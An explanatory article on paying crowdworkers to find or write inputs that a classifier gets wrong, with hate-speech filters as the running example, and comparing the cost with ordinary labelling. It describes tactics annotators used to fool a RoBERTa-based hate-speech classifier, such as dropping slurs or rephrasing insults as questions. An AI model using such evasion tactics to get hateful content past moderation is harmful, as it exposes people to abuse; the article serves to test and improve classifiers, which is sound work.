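# Paying people to find what a classifier misses, and what it costs compared with ordinary labelling

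## What a classifier blind spot is and how people are paid to find one

A classifier is a model that assigns inputs to categories, such as marking an email as spam or not spam. Many of its mistakes are on borderline inputs, where its score shows low confidence and the owner can send the input to a person. A blind spot is a whole kind of input that the classifier gets wrong with a score that shows near certainty. Since about 2010, researchers and companies have looked for blind spots by paying people to find or write inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Other people then confirm the right answer, and the owner uses the confirmed errors to test or retrain the classifier. Two simpler alternatives are to pay people to label existing items or to write examples without trying to fool a classifier.

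### A filter for hate speech

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a firm that rates web pages for advertisers. The advertisers do not want their ads beside hate speech, which is abuse aimed at people for a group trait such as religion or ethnic origin. The firm's classifier gives each page a "hate score". Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and the firm blocks every page that scores at or above a threshold of 0.5.

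A hateful page is a positive, an item of the category the firm is looking for. If it scores 0.2, the filter passes it as harmless, which is a miss, or false negative. If a harmless page scores 0.7, the filter blocks it, which is a false alarm. A lower threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms. False alarms can hurt people too. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's automated moderation was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only to another AI system. For the advertisers, though, a miss is the more serious error.

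Misses are hard to find because hateful pages are rare. Attenberg and colleagues put their prevalence, the share of all pages that are hateful, at less than 0.1%. If the prevalence is 0.1% and the filter errs on 5% of hateful pages and 5% of harmless ones, then 20,000 random pages will include about 20 hateful ones, and the filter will pass about one of them. A reviewer who reads all 20,000 pages to find that miss will also read about 1,000 false alarms. Skipping the pages that the filter blocked saves little work, since about 19,000 remain.

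Many categories are rarer still. Attenberg and Provost worked on a filter of this sort at the company AdSafe Media. Their 2009 paper, *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, gives a prevalence between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, depending on the category. At 1 in 10 million, a 5% miss rate (the share of positives that the filter misses) means one miss in 200 million pages.

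Even errors this infrequent add up at scale. If 0.1% of a billion pages are hateful and a filter misses 5% of those, it will pass 50,000 hateful pages. Customers report credit-card fraud, but the firm will usually never hear about these pages, so they stay up.

### Confident errors, slips and blind spots

The score also measures the filter's confidence. When a two-way filter blocks a page, its confidence is the score itself, and when it passes a page, its confidence is one minus the score. A page with a score of 0.48 therefore passes with a confidence of 0.52, and a page with a score of 0.03 passes with a confidence of 0.97. If both pages are hateful, both are misses, but only the first is likely to reach a human reviewer. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) illustrates this with photographs of cats, where people are asked only about the photographs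 the model is unsure of. It uses the usual names, "known unknown" for a doubtful case and "unknown unknown" for a confident error.

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, define the second term formally. Let *M*(*x*) be the category that the classifier assigns to an input *x*, let *y* be the true category, and let *c* be the classifier's confidence. Then *x* is an unknown unknown when

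*M*(*x*) ≠ *y* and *c* > *τ*

where *τ* is a confidence threshold that the investigator picks. It is a different number from the score at which the filter starts to block. Bansal and Weld also restrict the search to a "critical class", the verdict that is costly to get wrong. For the advertisers' filter that verdict is "harmless".

How much a single find means depends on *τ*. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, note that researchers typically set it at 0.65 for two-way classifiers, and object that many errors above that threshold are to be expected. If a filter's confidence is accurate, five in every hundred verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.95 will be wrong. Each of those five is an unknown unknown by the formal definition, but it is a random error that the score already allowed for. If thirty of the hundred are wrong,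 the filter is overconfident on those pages, which is useful for its owner to know, but finding a single error is not enough to show this.

The errors in a blind spot follow a pattern. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an imagined classifier whose training pictures contain only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Colour alone separates the two, so the classifier may learn to rely on it and then label white dogs as cats with high confidence. The hate speech filter could fail in the same way. Attenberg and colleagues mention hatred of dwarves and of data miners as real but very rare forms of hate speech. If the firm's training pages included no examples of one of these forms, the filter could miss nearly all of it.

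A long list of unknown unknowns may therefore contain only one blind spot. Bansal and Weld looked at the first five errors that an automatic search found in a classifier of cat and dog pictures. The search used the same reward for every error, and most of the five pictures showed a striped cat near a cage.

### Five kinds of paid work

An owner who wants to find errors, or wants new training examples, can buy human effort in five forms.

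| Kind of work | What the worker sees | What the worker produces | What the owner pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labelling | An existing page, from a random sample or some other selection | A label | Each judgement, whatever the page turns out to be |
| Active learning | An existing page that the model selected, usually one it is unsure of | A label | Each judgement |
| Guided search | A description of the category, and tools such as a search engine | An existing page of that category | Each page found |
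| Standard writing | A description of the category, and no model output | A new text with its label | Each text, or the writer's time |
| Adversarial writing | The same description, plus the classifier's output on the text | A new text that is meant to make the classifier err | Each text or the writer's time, sometimes with a bonus for success |

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) formally distinguishes labelling from searching. In a LABEL request, a person is given an item and names its category. In a SEARCH request, the person looks for a counterexample, such as a piece of hate speech that the filter missed.

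Active learning is a sensible way to settle borderline cases, but Attenberg and colleagues argue that it is the wrong way to find confident errors, because it spends the budget on inputs the model is unsure of. Lakkaraju and colleagues built a program that instead sorts confident verdicts into groups of similar items, sends a few from each group to a human labeller, and favours the groups where errors turn up. This is still labelling, and it can find only errors already in the owner's pool of items. If one page in a million belongs to a category, a pool of 100,000 pages will most likely contain no examples of it.

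In guided search, people look for examples themselves instead of labelling items drawn from a pool. A person with a search engine and some background knowledge can often find hateful pages quickly, however rare they are. Each example costs more than a label, though. In *Active Learning with Unbalanced Classes & Example-Generation Queries*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2018) priced a label at 3 cents and finding or writing a positive example at 15 cents, so that both jobs would pay about the same by the hour. AdSafe's analysts did both labelling and guided search, and Attenberg and Provost report that the mixture worked better in practice than either alone.

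Some projects fit more than one row of the table. In the study by Attenberg and colleagues, workers submitted existing pages, as in guided search, but they saw the classifier's verdict on each page and earned a larger bonus the more confident the classifier was in its error. Aroyo and Paritosh announced a contest that gave points for existing images on which human raters disagreed with the average score of several models.

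### One adversarial round

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators spend four rounds writing text to fool a hate speech classifier. The annotators earned £16 an hour whether or not they succeeded. The team built the classifier on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, and trained the first version on 11 public datasets with 468,928 entries in total.

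In the first round, annotators typed in a hateful or harmless text and immediately saw how the classifier judged it. They could use that feedback in their next attempt. If the classifier caught an insult, for example, the writer might remove the slur but keep the insult, or rephrase the idea as a question. The team learned from talking with the annotators that they did adapt in this way, though not always usefully. Some found a sentence pattern that fooled the classifier and entered it repeatedly, changing only the name of the group. The team banned such templates after the second round.

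Somebody else then checks the entry, because otherwise a writer could "beat" any classifier by calling a harmless sentence hateful. Attenberg and colleagues caught workers who submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about them. In the first round of Vidgen and colleagues' study, one other annotator checked every entry, and experts reviewed the 1,011 that failed this check and threw out 385. From the second round on, three to five annotators checked each original entry that had fooled the classifier. A confirmed miss is a text that the classifier passes but the reviewers agree is hateful. Agreement fell as the texts became subtler, from 0.815 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

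The team then retrained the classifier with the new entries. Each round produced about 10,000 entries, far fewer than the original 468,928, so the team gave them extra weight. For the third classifier, it repeated the first-round entries five times and the second-round entries a hundred times. The annotators then started another round against the new classifier.

The fooling rate, the share of entries that the classifier got wrong, fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the fourth. It counts false alarms as well as misses. Breaking it down by type of hate shows roughly where the classifier was weak. Over the last three rounds, texts that glorified hateful people or acts fooled the classifier 55.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% for threats.

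Annotators produced the other half of the material in those three rounds by taking an existing entry and making the smallest edit that would reverse its label, for example by redirecting an attack on black people at "the local council". They saw no model output while editing, so this half is standard writing.

*Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) describes a more recent variant that adds a step before retraining. Crowdworkers or a language model extrapolate from known errors to ones nobody has seen yet, and the new examples cover both.

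### Three uses for the examples

The owner of the filter may want to find out what kinds of hate speech it misses, measure how often it misses hate speech, or improve the filter. Examples that are good for one of these purposes can be poor for another.

Finding errors places the fewest requirements on the examples people collect. The examples must be real errors and should be varied, but they don't need to resemble ordinary traffic. A confirmed miss of a new kind is useful even if such pages appear only once a year.

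Estimating how often errors occur requires a denominator. Two hundred confirmed misses prove that the filter can fail, but they do not show what share of hateful pages it lets through. The fooling rate does not give that share either, because it depends on the writers' skill and instructions. Hateful entries make up 54% of the Vidgen dataset but less than 0.1% of web pages. Lin and colleagues warn that examples workers find or generate often come from a different distribution than the one the classifier will face.

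Purpose-written tests can overstate how well a classifier works. *HateDay* (2024), which assembled a representative sample of one day's posts on Twitter, found that academic datasets and functional tests (sets of short cases, each of which probes one form of hate speech) largely overestimated how well detection models did on random posts. To estimate frequency, the firm still has to pay for ordinary labelling of a random sample, which is expensive. It can sample some ranges of the classifier's score more heavily than others, as long as it corrects for this afterwards.

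When the examples will be used to retrain the classifier, it is unclear in advance whether confident errors are the best ones to buy. Attenberg and colleagues warn that too many examples of a model's biggest mistakes can be catastrophic for learning, much as a few extreme points can pull a fitted line away from the rest of the data. But they also note that boosting methods gain a great deal from giving extra weight to current errors. Bansal and Weld, whose own method looks for unknown unknowns, think active learning is probably more appropriate for improving the classifier.

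### Two different claims about cost

Evidence that paying people to look for a classifier's misses is cheaper than ordinary labelling is not evidence that it is cheaper than paying them to write examples without the classifier. At 3 cents a label, reading 20,000 random pages to find one of the filter's misses costs $600. At 15 cents each, workers could instead find or write 20 hateful texts for $3 without using the filter. The firm can then run those texts through the filter at almost no cost, and if the filter misses them at the same 5% rate, one of the 20 will be a miss. The prices are only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the cost of checking labels. But nearly all of the saving comes from not having to sift through harmless pages, which workers also avoid when they write without the classifier.

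Adversarial writing therefore has to cost less than $3 per text that fools the classifier. It will if showing writers the classifier's output raises the fooling rate by a larger factor than it raises the cost of each text. Writers may need several attempts per success, and somebody has to run the system that scores their drafts. Vidgen and colleagues say their project would have been impossible without an online interface and a server that returned verdicts quickly.

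The same distinction applies to retraining. A fair test would compare the retrained classifier with one trained on standard writing bought for the same money. The Vidgen project did not make this comparison. Accuracy on HateCheck, a set of functional tests, rose from 60% for the project's first classifier to 95% for its fourth, but the later classifiers had learned from both adversarial and standard texts, and from more data. The gain is a good argument for buying purpose-written examples, but it doesn't show whether the annotators needed to see the classifier's output while they wrote.

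## Theory and simulations of when searching or writing is cheaper than labelling

The comparison of $600 with $3 uses one pair of prices, one prevalence and one miss rate. A few short formulas show how the result changes with those numbers.

### What a positive and a miss cost

Let *L* be the price of a label, *p* the prevalence and *m* the filter's miss rate. A person who labels random pages reads on average 1/*p* pages for each positive, and the filter misses only a share *m* of the positives. Random labelling therefore costs

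*L* / *p* per positive, and

*L* / (*p* × *m*) per miss.

Guided search and standard writing cost *G* per positive, a price that does not depend directly on prevalence. Random labelling costs *L*/*p* per positive, so search and writing are cheaper when *G* < *L*/*p*, or equivalently when *p* < *L*/*G*. Lin and colleagues set *L* at 3 cents and *G* at 15 cents, which gives a break-even prevalence of 20%. At 2% prevalence, a dollar buys ten times as many positives through search or writing as through random labelling.

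| Prevalence | Positive, by random labelling | Positive, by search or writing | Miss, by random labelling | Miss, by search or writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 cents | 15 cents | $1.20 | $3 |
| 20% | 15 cents | 15 cents | $3 | $3 |
| 2% | $1.50 | 15 cents | $30 | $3 |
| 0.1% | $30 | 15 cents | $600 | $3 |
| 1 in 10 million | $300,000 | 15 cents | $6 million | $3 |

The table assumes that the filter misses 5% of positives however the owner obtains them. It also gives averages, and the bill for labelling can be much higher. An owner who labels 20,000 random pages at a prevalence of 0.1% has a 37% chance of finding no misses. For a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, the owner needs about 60,000 labels, which cost $1,800.

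Adversarial writing needs a slightly different formula, because many attempts fail. Let *W* be the price of writing one attempt, *K* the price of checking it, and *s* the share of attempts that end as confirmed misses. Then a confirmed miss costs

(*W* + *K*) / *s*

and adversarial writing beats random labelling when

*s* > *p* × *m* × (*W* + *K*) / *L*.

Suppose an attempt costs 15 cents to write and three reviewers check it for 3 cents each, for a total of 24 cents. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a miss rate of 5%, writing breaks even with ordinary labelling at one confirmed miss in 2,500 attempts, which almost anyone could manage. If half of all items are positive and the miss rate is the same, writers need one in five, and labelling becomes competitive.

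Prevalence does not affect the comparison with standard writing. At the same prices, and with a check on every text, ordinary hateful texts cost 24 cents each and the filter misses 5% of them, so each confirmed miss costs $4.80. If writing against the filter takes twice as long, an attempt costs 30 cents to write and 9 cents to check, and the writers must succeed in just over 8% of their attempts to match that cost per miss.

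The owner can save money by checking only the texts that the filter passed, but mislabelled texts are concentrated among them. If 10 in every 100 supposedly hateful texts are really harmless, the filter will pass 4.5 of the 90 hateful texts and 9.5 of the 10 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the apparent misses will be false. Reviewing all 14 costs only $1.26 and brings the price of a confirmed miss to about $3.60.

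This problem is worse with random labelling. At these rates, a labeller who wrongly calls 1% of harmless pages hateful will report about 190 false misses for each real one. Checking them adds about $17 to the $600.

All of these thresholds depend on the price of a label. If software could label pages as well as people do for a hundredth of the price, the break-even prevalence would fall from 20% to 0.2%, and 20,000 labels would cost $6.

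### How one known positive saves labels

The formulas treat all positives as equally useful. But for an owner training a classifier, a single positive can be worth far more than its share of the budget, because it shows where to look for others. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* analyses this for a very simple case.

In a simple model, every page is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and the hateful pages fill one interval. The learner has to locate that interval well enough to misclassify at most a share *ε* of all pages. If it can only request labels, it needs on the order of 1/*ε* of them, because the interval may be only slightly wider than *ε*. Until a labelled page falls inside the interval, every label is "harmless" and rules out very few of its possible positions.

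Once the learner has one hateful page, it can find each edge by repeated halving. To find the left edge, it gets a label for the page midway between 0 and the known hateful page. The edge lies to the left of that midpoint if the page there is hateful, and to the right if it is harmless. Each label halves the remaining interval, so each edge takes about log₂(1/*ε*) labels. For an error of 0.1%, finding both edges takes about 20 labels instead of about 1,000. At Lin and colleagues' prices, one search and 20 labels cost 75 cents, compared with $30 for labelling alone.

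Real categories have several parts, so the paper extends the example to *k* separate intervals, which could stand for *k* kinds of hate speech with harmless pages in between. Its basic algorithm, LARCH, starts with the simplest classifier, which classifies every page as harmless, and a person searches for a counterexample. The first hateful page proves that this classifier is too simple, so the algorithm moves to classifiers with one interval and uses labels to narrow down the edges. The person then searches for another counterexample. If they find a hateful page far outside the interval, the algorithm moves to two intervals, and so on. When they find nothing, the algorithm halves the allowed error and has more pages labelled, until it reaches the target error.

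The paper proves that, with high probability, LARCH needs at most *k* + log₂(1/*ε*) searches, which is at most 15 for five intervals and an error of 0.1%. The number of labels it needs grows with powers of *k* and of log(1/*ε*), while a learner without search needs a number that grows with 1/*ε*. An owner can't use these growth rates to price a project. For the same five intervals and 0.1% error, the bound on labels is well above 1,000, even without the constants it omits. The advantage is certain only for much smaller errors.

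The theorem requires a page that every classifier still under consideration gets wrong. A counterexample to a single classifier isn't enough, because it could lie just beyond the edge of the interval, where it would correct the edge slightly and carry almost no information about other pages. An error shared by all the remaining classifiers is closer to a blind spot than to a slip, so the result supports paying searchers for systematic errors, not for errors in general.

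LARCH also assumes that the searcher will find any counterexample that exists and label it correctly, so it treats a search that finds nothing as proof that there is none. A real searcher who finds nothing may have run out of ideas. This is most likely with the kinds of hate speech that nobody thought of when the firm built the filter.

The paper also covers the case where a search costs more than a label. A later version of the algorithm requests about *τ* labels before each search, where *τ* is the price of a search divided by the price of a label, so that it spends similar amounts on both. If *n* is the paper's estimate of the labels needed, a budget of 2(*n* + *kτ*) label prices is enough to reach the target. With searches at 15 cents and labels at 3 cents, *τ* is 5, and five intervals (*k* = 5) add only 50 label prices to the budget. A high price per search therefore adds little to the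 total as long as the learner needs few searches. If searches are cheaper than labels, the owner could in principle do without labels, because the paper shows how to replace any label request with a search request that narrows the possibilities at least as much.

### Simulated searches for rare pages

Attenberg and Provost had already made the comparison with data in their working paper of 2009 and 2010. They call guided search "guided learning". Of their six data sets, one had 35,000 web pages labelled for adult content, one had 55,000 labelled for guns and other weapons, three came from a web directory, and one came from newsgroup posts. The data sets had between about 20 and 200 negatives for every positive.

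On each set they trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on examples chosen in four ways. Random sampling was the baseline. Two methods were forms of active learning. Uncertainty sampling picks the items whose predicted labels are least certain, and the other method picks items for which a committee of models gives conflicting predictions. The fourth was guided search, which they simulated by drawing equal numbers of positives and negatives at random from items whose labels they already knew. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

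With the same number of examples, guided search did far better on all six sets. Attenberg and Provost then removed positives from one of the directory sets to produce skews from 5 to 1 up to 10,000 to 1. At the highest skew, neither random nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find even one positive in 10,000 draws. The formula predicts this for random sampling, since 10,000 draws should contain about one. Uncertainty sampling did no better because the uncertainty scores of a model trained without any positives are not a useful guide to finding them.

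Active learning can also stall later on, as it did on the newsgroup posts. With uncertainty sampling, AUC rose quickly, stopped improving for a long time, and then rose again. Attenberg and Provost tracked each positive's position in the model's ranking throughout. During the plateau, groups of positives were spread across the ranking, some of them among the posts that the model confidently classified as negative. Uncertainty sampling did not select those until it had used up the more uncertain posts. Some positives had still not moved at the end, when the AUC suggested a very good model. These groups were blind spots that remained while the labelling budget went to the posts the model was least certain about.

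After experiments in which every example cost the same, Attenberg and Provost set the price of a label at 1 and varied the price of a searched example from 0.5 to 16, doubling it at each step. A search could cost less than a label because a person using a search engine may find a plain case of hate speech faster than they can read a borderline page and decide whether it counts. On the newsgroup data, guided search and uncertainty sampling gave about equal value for money when a search cost 8 labels. Attenberg and Provost report that, in practice, paid online workers supplied several hundred positive pages at about double the price of labelling the same number, which is a quarter of the break-even price. They warn, however, that cost and time may change as the number of requested pages increases.

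A break-even price of 8 labels is much less favourable to search than the formula for positives implies. With 80 negatives to each positive, random labelling takes 81 labels to find one positive, so search should pay off at any price below 81 labels. Part of the gap arises because the simulation applied the search price to negatives too. Half the examples were negatives, so each positive effectively cost 16 labels. Attenberg and Provost note that an owner could take random pages and assume they are negative, which would halve the bill. The rest of the gap is presumably due to uncertainty sampling, which finds positives faster than random sampling once the model has learned something, and to the labelled negatives, which also improve the model. An owner who wants a better classifier should therefore expect a smaller saving from search than one who only wants a collection of positives.

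The break-even price also varies between data sets. Attenberg, Melville and Provost (2010), in *Guided Feature Labeling for Budget-Sensitive Learning Under Extreme Class Imbalance*, repeated the comparison on adult-content pages with a skew of about 80 to 1. Guided search still did much better than uncertainty sampling, even at high prices. They also simulated asking people for telltale words instead of pages. Words that cost as much as 2 labels each were about as good value as whole pages that cost as much as 8 labels each.

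Attenberg and Provost also tried using guided search first and active learning second, since guided search is good at finding new kinds of positives and active learning is good at settling borderline cases. The program buys searched examples in batches and, after each batch, estimates the classifier's accuracy by cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest). When the gain in accuracy per unit of money spent falls below a set threshold, it switches to buying labels for uncertain items. On the newsgroup data, at the break-even price of 8, the switch came after spending the price of about 2,000 labels, and performance then rose steeply. The combination reached an AUC in the high 0.9s for much less money than either method alone.

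### An algorithm that chooses what to buy next

If this rule's threshold is set badly, the program switches much too early or much too late, and it can never switch back. In 2018, Lin and colleagues replaced the rule with MB-CB ("Make Balanced – Cost Bound"), an algorithm that keeps comparing the cost of getting a positive from each source.

The algorithm treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to spend money on several slot machines, including bad ones, to learn which pays best. Each machine represents a way of buying examples. The final version has two, active learning at 3 cents a label and generation of positive examples at 15 cents each.

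1. For each method, take the estimated cost of one positive and subtract a bonus for lack of experience, √(*e* × log *N* / *n*). Here *N* is the number of batches bought so far, *n* is the number bought with this method, and *e* is a constant that sets how much to explore. Lin and colleagues set *e* to 1.
2. Choose the method with the lowest result, and buy a batch of 50 examples. A batch of labels costs $1.50 and a batch of generated positives costs $7.50.
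3. Put all the positives into the training set, and balance them with three negatives each. Generated positives arrive without negatives, so the algorithm adds random items from the pool and assumes that they are negative. Labelling usually produces too many negatives, so it throws the excess away.
4. Update the estimated cost of a positive from the method's record so far, retrain the classifier, and repeat until the budget runs out.

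A batch of 50 labels has to contain ten positives to match the price of 15 cents. At a skew of 999 to 1, the first random batch will most likely contain none, and labelling soon looks very expensive. In the experiments, MB-CB began with labels because they were cheap, got few positives and switched to generation. It switched back to labelling once the generated positives had made the classifier good enough to choose promising items. The threshold rule cannot switch back because it moves in only one direction.

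Lin and colleagues tested the algorithm on 422,937 news headlines in four topics: entertainment, business, health, and science and technology. They made each topic the positive category in turn and varied the skew in six steps, from 1 to 999 negatives per positive. Every method had $100 to spend. At the highest skew, that buys either about 3,300 random labels, three of them positive, or 666 generated positives. They measured performance by averaging F1 over the whole course of spending. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are positive with the share of positives that the classifier flags.

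Active learning alone did well when the topics were balanced, but learned nothing at the highest skews. Guided search alone did well only at high skews. MB-CB was the most robust method, and beat Attenberg and Provost's switching rule by an average of 14.3 points over the 24 combinations of topic and skew. The paper's abstract gives 14.3 as the largest gain, but its results section and conclusion give it as the average. The switching rule did not clearly improve on guided search alone.

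Two ideas that looked cheaper failed. One was to label the items that the current classifier already thought were positive. Uncertainty sampling found more positives, apparently because the early classifiers could not yet tell the categories apart. Once a classifier can pick out positives reliably, additional ones are less useful.

The other was to pay 10 cents for a "near miss", a negative that a worker makes by changing a positive as little as possible. For the relation "died in", a worker might turn "He died yesterday in Prague" into "He did not die yesterday". Lin and colleagues collected such edits for five relations between people and places. To keep the edits varied, they banned any word that workers had already used too often. Near misses were not the best use of the money at any skew. Random labelling was far better when the categories were balanced. When positives were rare, it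 was better to spend the money on more positives and take negatives from the pool for free, since paying for near misses left a training set 40% smaller.

Near misses resemble the minimal edits in the Vidgen project, so this result is a reason for caution about their price. But it doesn't settle their value, because Lin and colleagues used logistic regression and tested it on ordinary sentences. A classifier that has learned to rely on the word "died" will make few errors on such sentences and many on a test that includes denials.

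### Do real searchers behave like the simulation?

Attenberg and Provost's simulated searcher draws at random from all the positives. Real people use search engines, think of some kinds of positive sooner than others, and may never think of some at all. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge that the simulation could be wrong in either direction, because real searchers might find unusually informative examples, or might miss part of the category because of their own biases and the search engine's.

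One direct check compared the simulation with real searches for web pages. *Methods, systems, and media for providing direct and hybrid data acquisition approaches*, an Integral Ad Science patent that covers the same technique and six data sets, describes the method. Reviewers looked for equal numbers of adult and non-adult pages, and the developers compared classifiers trained on these pages with classifiers from the simulation. The two behaved similarly, according to the 2010 paper by Attenberg, Melville and Provost. However, adult content is an easy category for such a test because most people know how to search for it.

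Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, asked five data scientists for search queries that would find positives in a collection of Amazon reviews. This gave between 15 and 25 queries for each of four tasks, such as recognising reviews of books. A program then simulated the labelling by running the queries and looking up the known labels, stopping after 200 labels. It used search only until it had two positives, then switched to random sampling or active learning.

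Starting with a search made little difference on three tasks, where positives made up between 25% and 78% of the reviews. It helped substantially on the fourth, film and television reviews, where positives made up 6.45%. These results fit the break-even prevalence of 20%, although Levonian and colleagues did not estimate what searching costs. The human queries did about as well as the idealised search Attenberg and Provost used, and sometimes did better on the rarest category. Levonian and colleagues conclude that the earlier simulations may have understated the benefit of search. But 6.45% is about 65 times the prevalence of hate speech on the advertisers' pages, and two good queries are enough to find two film reviews. The study does not show whether people can cover a category with many obscure parts.

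Some of the queries failed. "Rotten tomatoes" and "cinema" found no film or television reviews among the 10,000 in the collection. A typical query raised the share of positives in the results by only ten percentage points, so the user still had to label what came back. In such a system, searching makes labelling more productive, and the owner pays for both the searching and the labelling.

### Found examples differ from natural ones

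Lin and colleagues' main experiment dealt with this problem better than the earlier simulations had. They used 1,000 headlines per topic that paid workers had found on the web, instead of random draws from the headline collection, and tested the classifiers on headlines from that collection. The 14.3-point gain comes from this setting, which they describe as far more challenging. So found examples can be useful even when they come from different sources than the test items.

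Lin and colleagues call it an important technical weakness that MB-CB does not account for the difference. The algorithm considers only the number of positives and their price. If workers keep sending in the same sort of headline, each one still counts as a full positive, and the algorithm keeps buying them as long as they are cheap. It chooses labelling over generation only when labelling supplies positives at a lower price, regardless of which positives are more like those the classifier will be used on.

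Automatically selecting all pages that contain certain phrases can raise the prevalence by orders of magnitude before anyone labels a page. In Attenberg and Provost's experience, though, this biases the collection substantially more than human searchers do, because a list of phrases is inflexible. If the test pages come through the same filter, they leave out the same kinds of pages, and the classifier's score will be misleadingly high.

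Levonian and colleagues measured how much selective sampling can bias a user's estimate of a classifier's performance. They compared the F1 estimated by cross-validation on the items the user had labelled with the true F1 on 10,000 other reviews. With uncertainty sampling, the estimate after 200 labels was more than 0.1 too low on three of the four tasks. Starting with a search tended to make the estimate too high at first. Choosing two items in every batch of ten at random, and estimating performance from those alone, reduced the bias but made the estimates less stable.

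### The price of each further example

The formulas and simulations use one price for every example. Attenberg and Provost suspect this is too simple, because the price of a search probably rises as people use up the examples that are easy to find and start looking for rarer kinds.

How much a rising search price matters depends on prevalence. At 2%, the price of a found positive can rise tenfold, from 15 cents to $1.50, before random labelling is as cheap. At 0.1%, it can rise two hundredfold, to $30. For very rare categories, search stays cheaper even if its price rises steeply. For moderately rare ones, a steep rise is a good reason to start with search and switch to labelling later, as both the threshold rule and MB-CB do.

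The Integral Ad Science patent suggests ways to keep the price down. Workers can submit search queries or directory pages that lead to many positives, so the owner doesn't pay for each page separately. When part of a category has too few examples, the owner can change the instructions to ask for more. The company also checked submissions for duplicates and could send them to labellers for confirmation. The cost of each positive found should include the labellers' pay.

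Some categories are nearly impossible for people to search for. Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplar Guided Active Learning*, wanted examples of each meaning of a word. On the internet, "bass" usually refers to music and much less often to a fish, and a search engine cannot limit its results to one meaning. An old meaning, a fibre for making mats, may not occur in the collection, and a person could waste hours looking for it.

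Hartford and colleagues' program starts from one example sentence for each meaning of a word, which a dictionary can supply. A language model turns every sentence into a list of numbers, so that similar uses of the word lie close together. The program sends a human labeller mostly sentences near the example, along with some more distant ones, and corrects for this preference when it estimates how common the meaning is. Once it has found a real case, it switches to active learning. If the meaning is, with high probability, rarer than a chosen limit, the program stops looking for it. They prove that this approach costs only logarithmically more than a method that is given the frequency of each meaning from the start.

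With a program that looks for pages similar to a known example, the owner pays the labelling price divided by the share of positives among those pages for each positive found. At 3 cents a label, that is cheaper than a 15-cent search whenever more than one similar page in five is a positive. Given a confirmed miss, the program could look for similar pages that the filter also passed. But somebody has to supply the first example, and nobody has one for an unknown blind spot.

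### A positive is not yet a miss

These simulations all counted positives or measured how well a classifier learned from them, and none counted the errors of a finished filter. The $3 per miss in the table depends on the filter missing found pages as often as natural ones. It may miss them less often, because people with a search engine tend to find clear-cut cases first, and a filter trained on similar pages will probably catch nearly all of them.

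If the filter misses only 1% of the pages that searchers find, each miss costs $15 instead of $3. The rate would have to fall to 1 in 4,000 before random labelling, at $600 per miss, became competitive, so search is still a safe choice for an owner who wants some misses of any kind. It is much less safe for an owner who wants to find a particular blind spot without knowing what it is. If the searchers think of the same kinds of hate speech as the people who collected the training pages, they can submit thousands of pages without including one from the blind spot. Random labelling will eventually find one, but if such pages are one in a million, the first costs about $30,000 to find, even if the filter misses all of them.

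Attenberg and Provost saw this difficulty in 2010 and proposed guiding people's searches away from cases the model already recognises and towards unexplored parts of the category, though they did not yet know how. *Beat the Machine* was one attempt, paying larger bonuses for errors the model made with more confidence.

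## Crowd trials that pay for confident errors

*Beat the Machine* was created to fix a weakness in guided search. In a talk about the project, *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis (2011) explained that workers paid to find example pages had no reason to look for new kinds. After a while they submitted pages much like those the firm already had, and the classifier stopped improving. Its cross-validation scores stayed excellent because the test pages had the same gaps as the training pages.

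Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid workers for finding pages that a classifier got wrong. They tested two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, and recruited the workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They published a journal version in 2015.

### Four versions of the task

In the first version, workers submitted the addresses of pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five pages, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each error. Trusted reviewers then decided what each page really was, which took between a few minutes and a few hours. Until then, workers did not know whether they were doing well.

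The second version showed the classifier's verdict at once. A worker who disagreed could submit the page for provisional points, which turned into cash after a reviewer confirmed the error. But workers soon noticed that false alarms were much easier to find than misses. In the example of 20,000 random pages, the filter makes about 1,000 false alarms and one miss, so a bonus for any error mostly pays for false alarms. The cheats who disputed every verdict were also a problem in this version.

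The team then split the task in two. In one task, workers looked only for hateful pages that the classifier passed, and in the other, only for harmless pages that it blocked. The system could then reject many entries without a reviewer. In the first task, for example, a page that the classifier clearly flagged as hateful could not be a miss. Under the earlier rules, a worker could have claimed that the same page was harmless and hoped that the reviewer would agree.

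A flat bonus still paid as much for a hateful page scored 0.48 as for one scored 0.03. In the final version, the bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong label. An error at close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and an error at 75% earned proportionally less. Workers also received a small bonus for pages that the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence, such as a hateful page that it rated 60% likely to be hateful.

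### What the workers found

Attenberg and colleagues compared the bounty with the usual quality check, in which people label a sample stratified by score. The team divided the score range from 0 to 1 into equal bands and drew the same number of pages from each. Doubtful pages make up a much larger share of this sample than of ordinary traffic, so the check finds more errors than random sampling does.

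For hate speech, the classifier misclassified 27% of the pages workers submitted, compared with 9% of those in the stratified sample. For adult content, it misclassified 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the errors workers found for the bounty were severe, meaning the classifier had passed an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence. Most errors in the stratified sample were close to the decision threshold.

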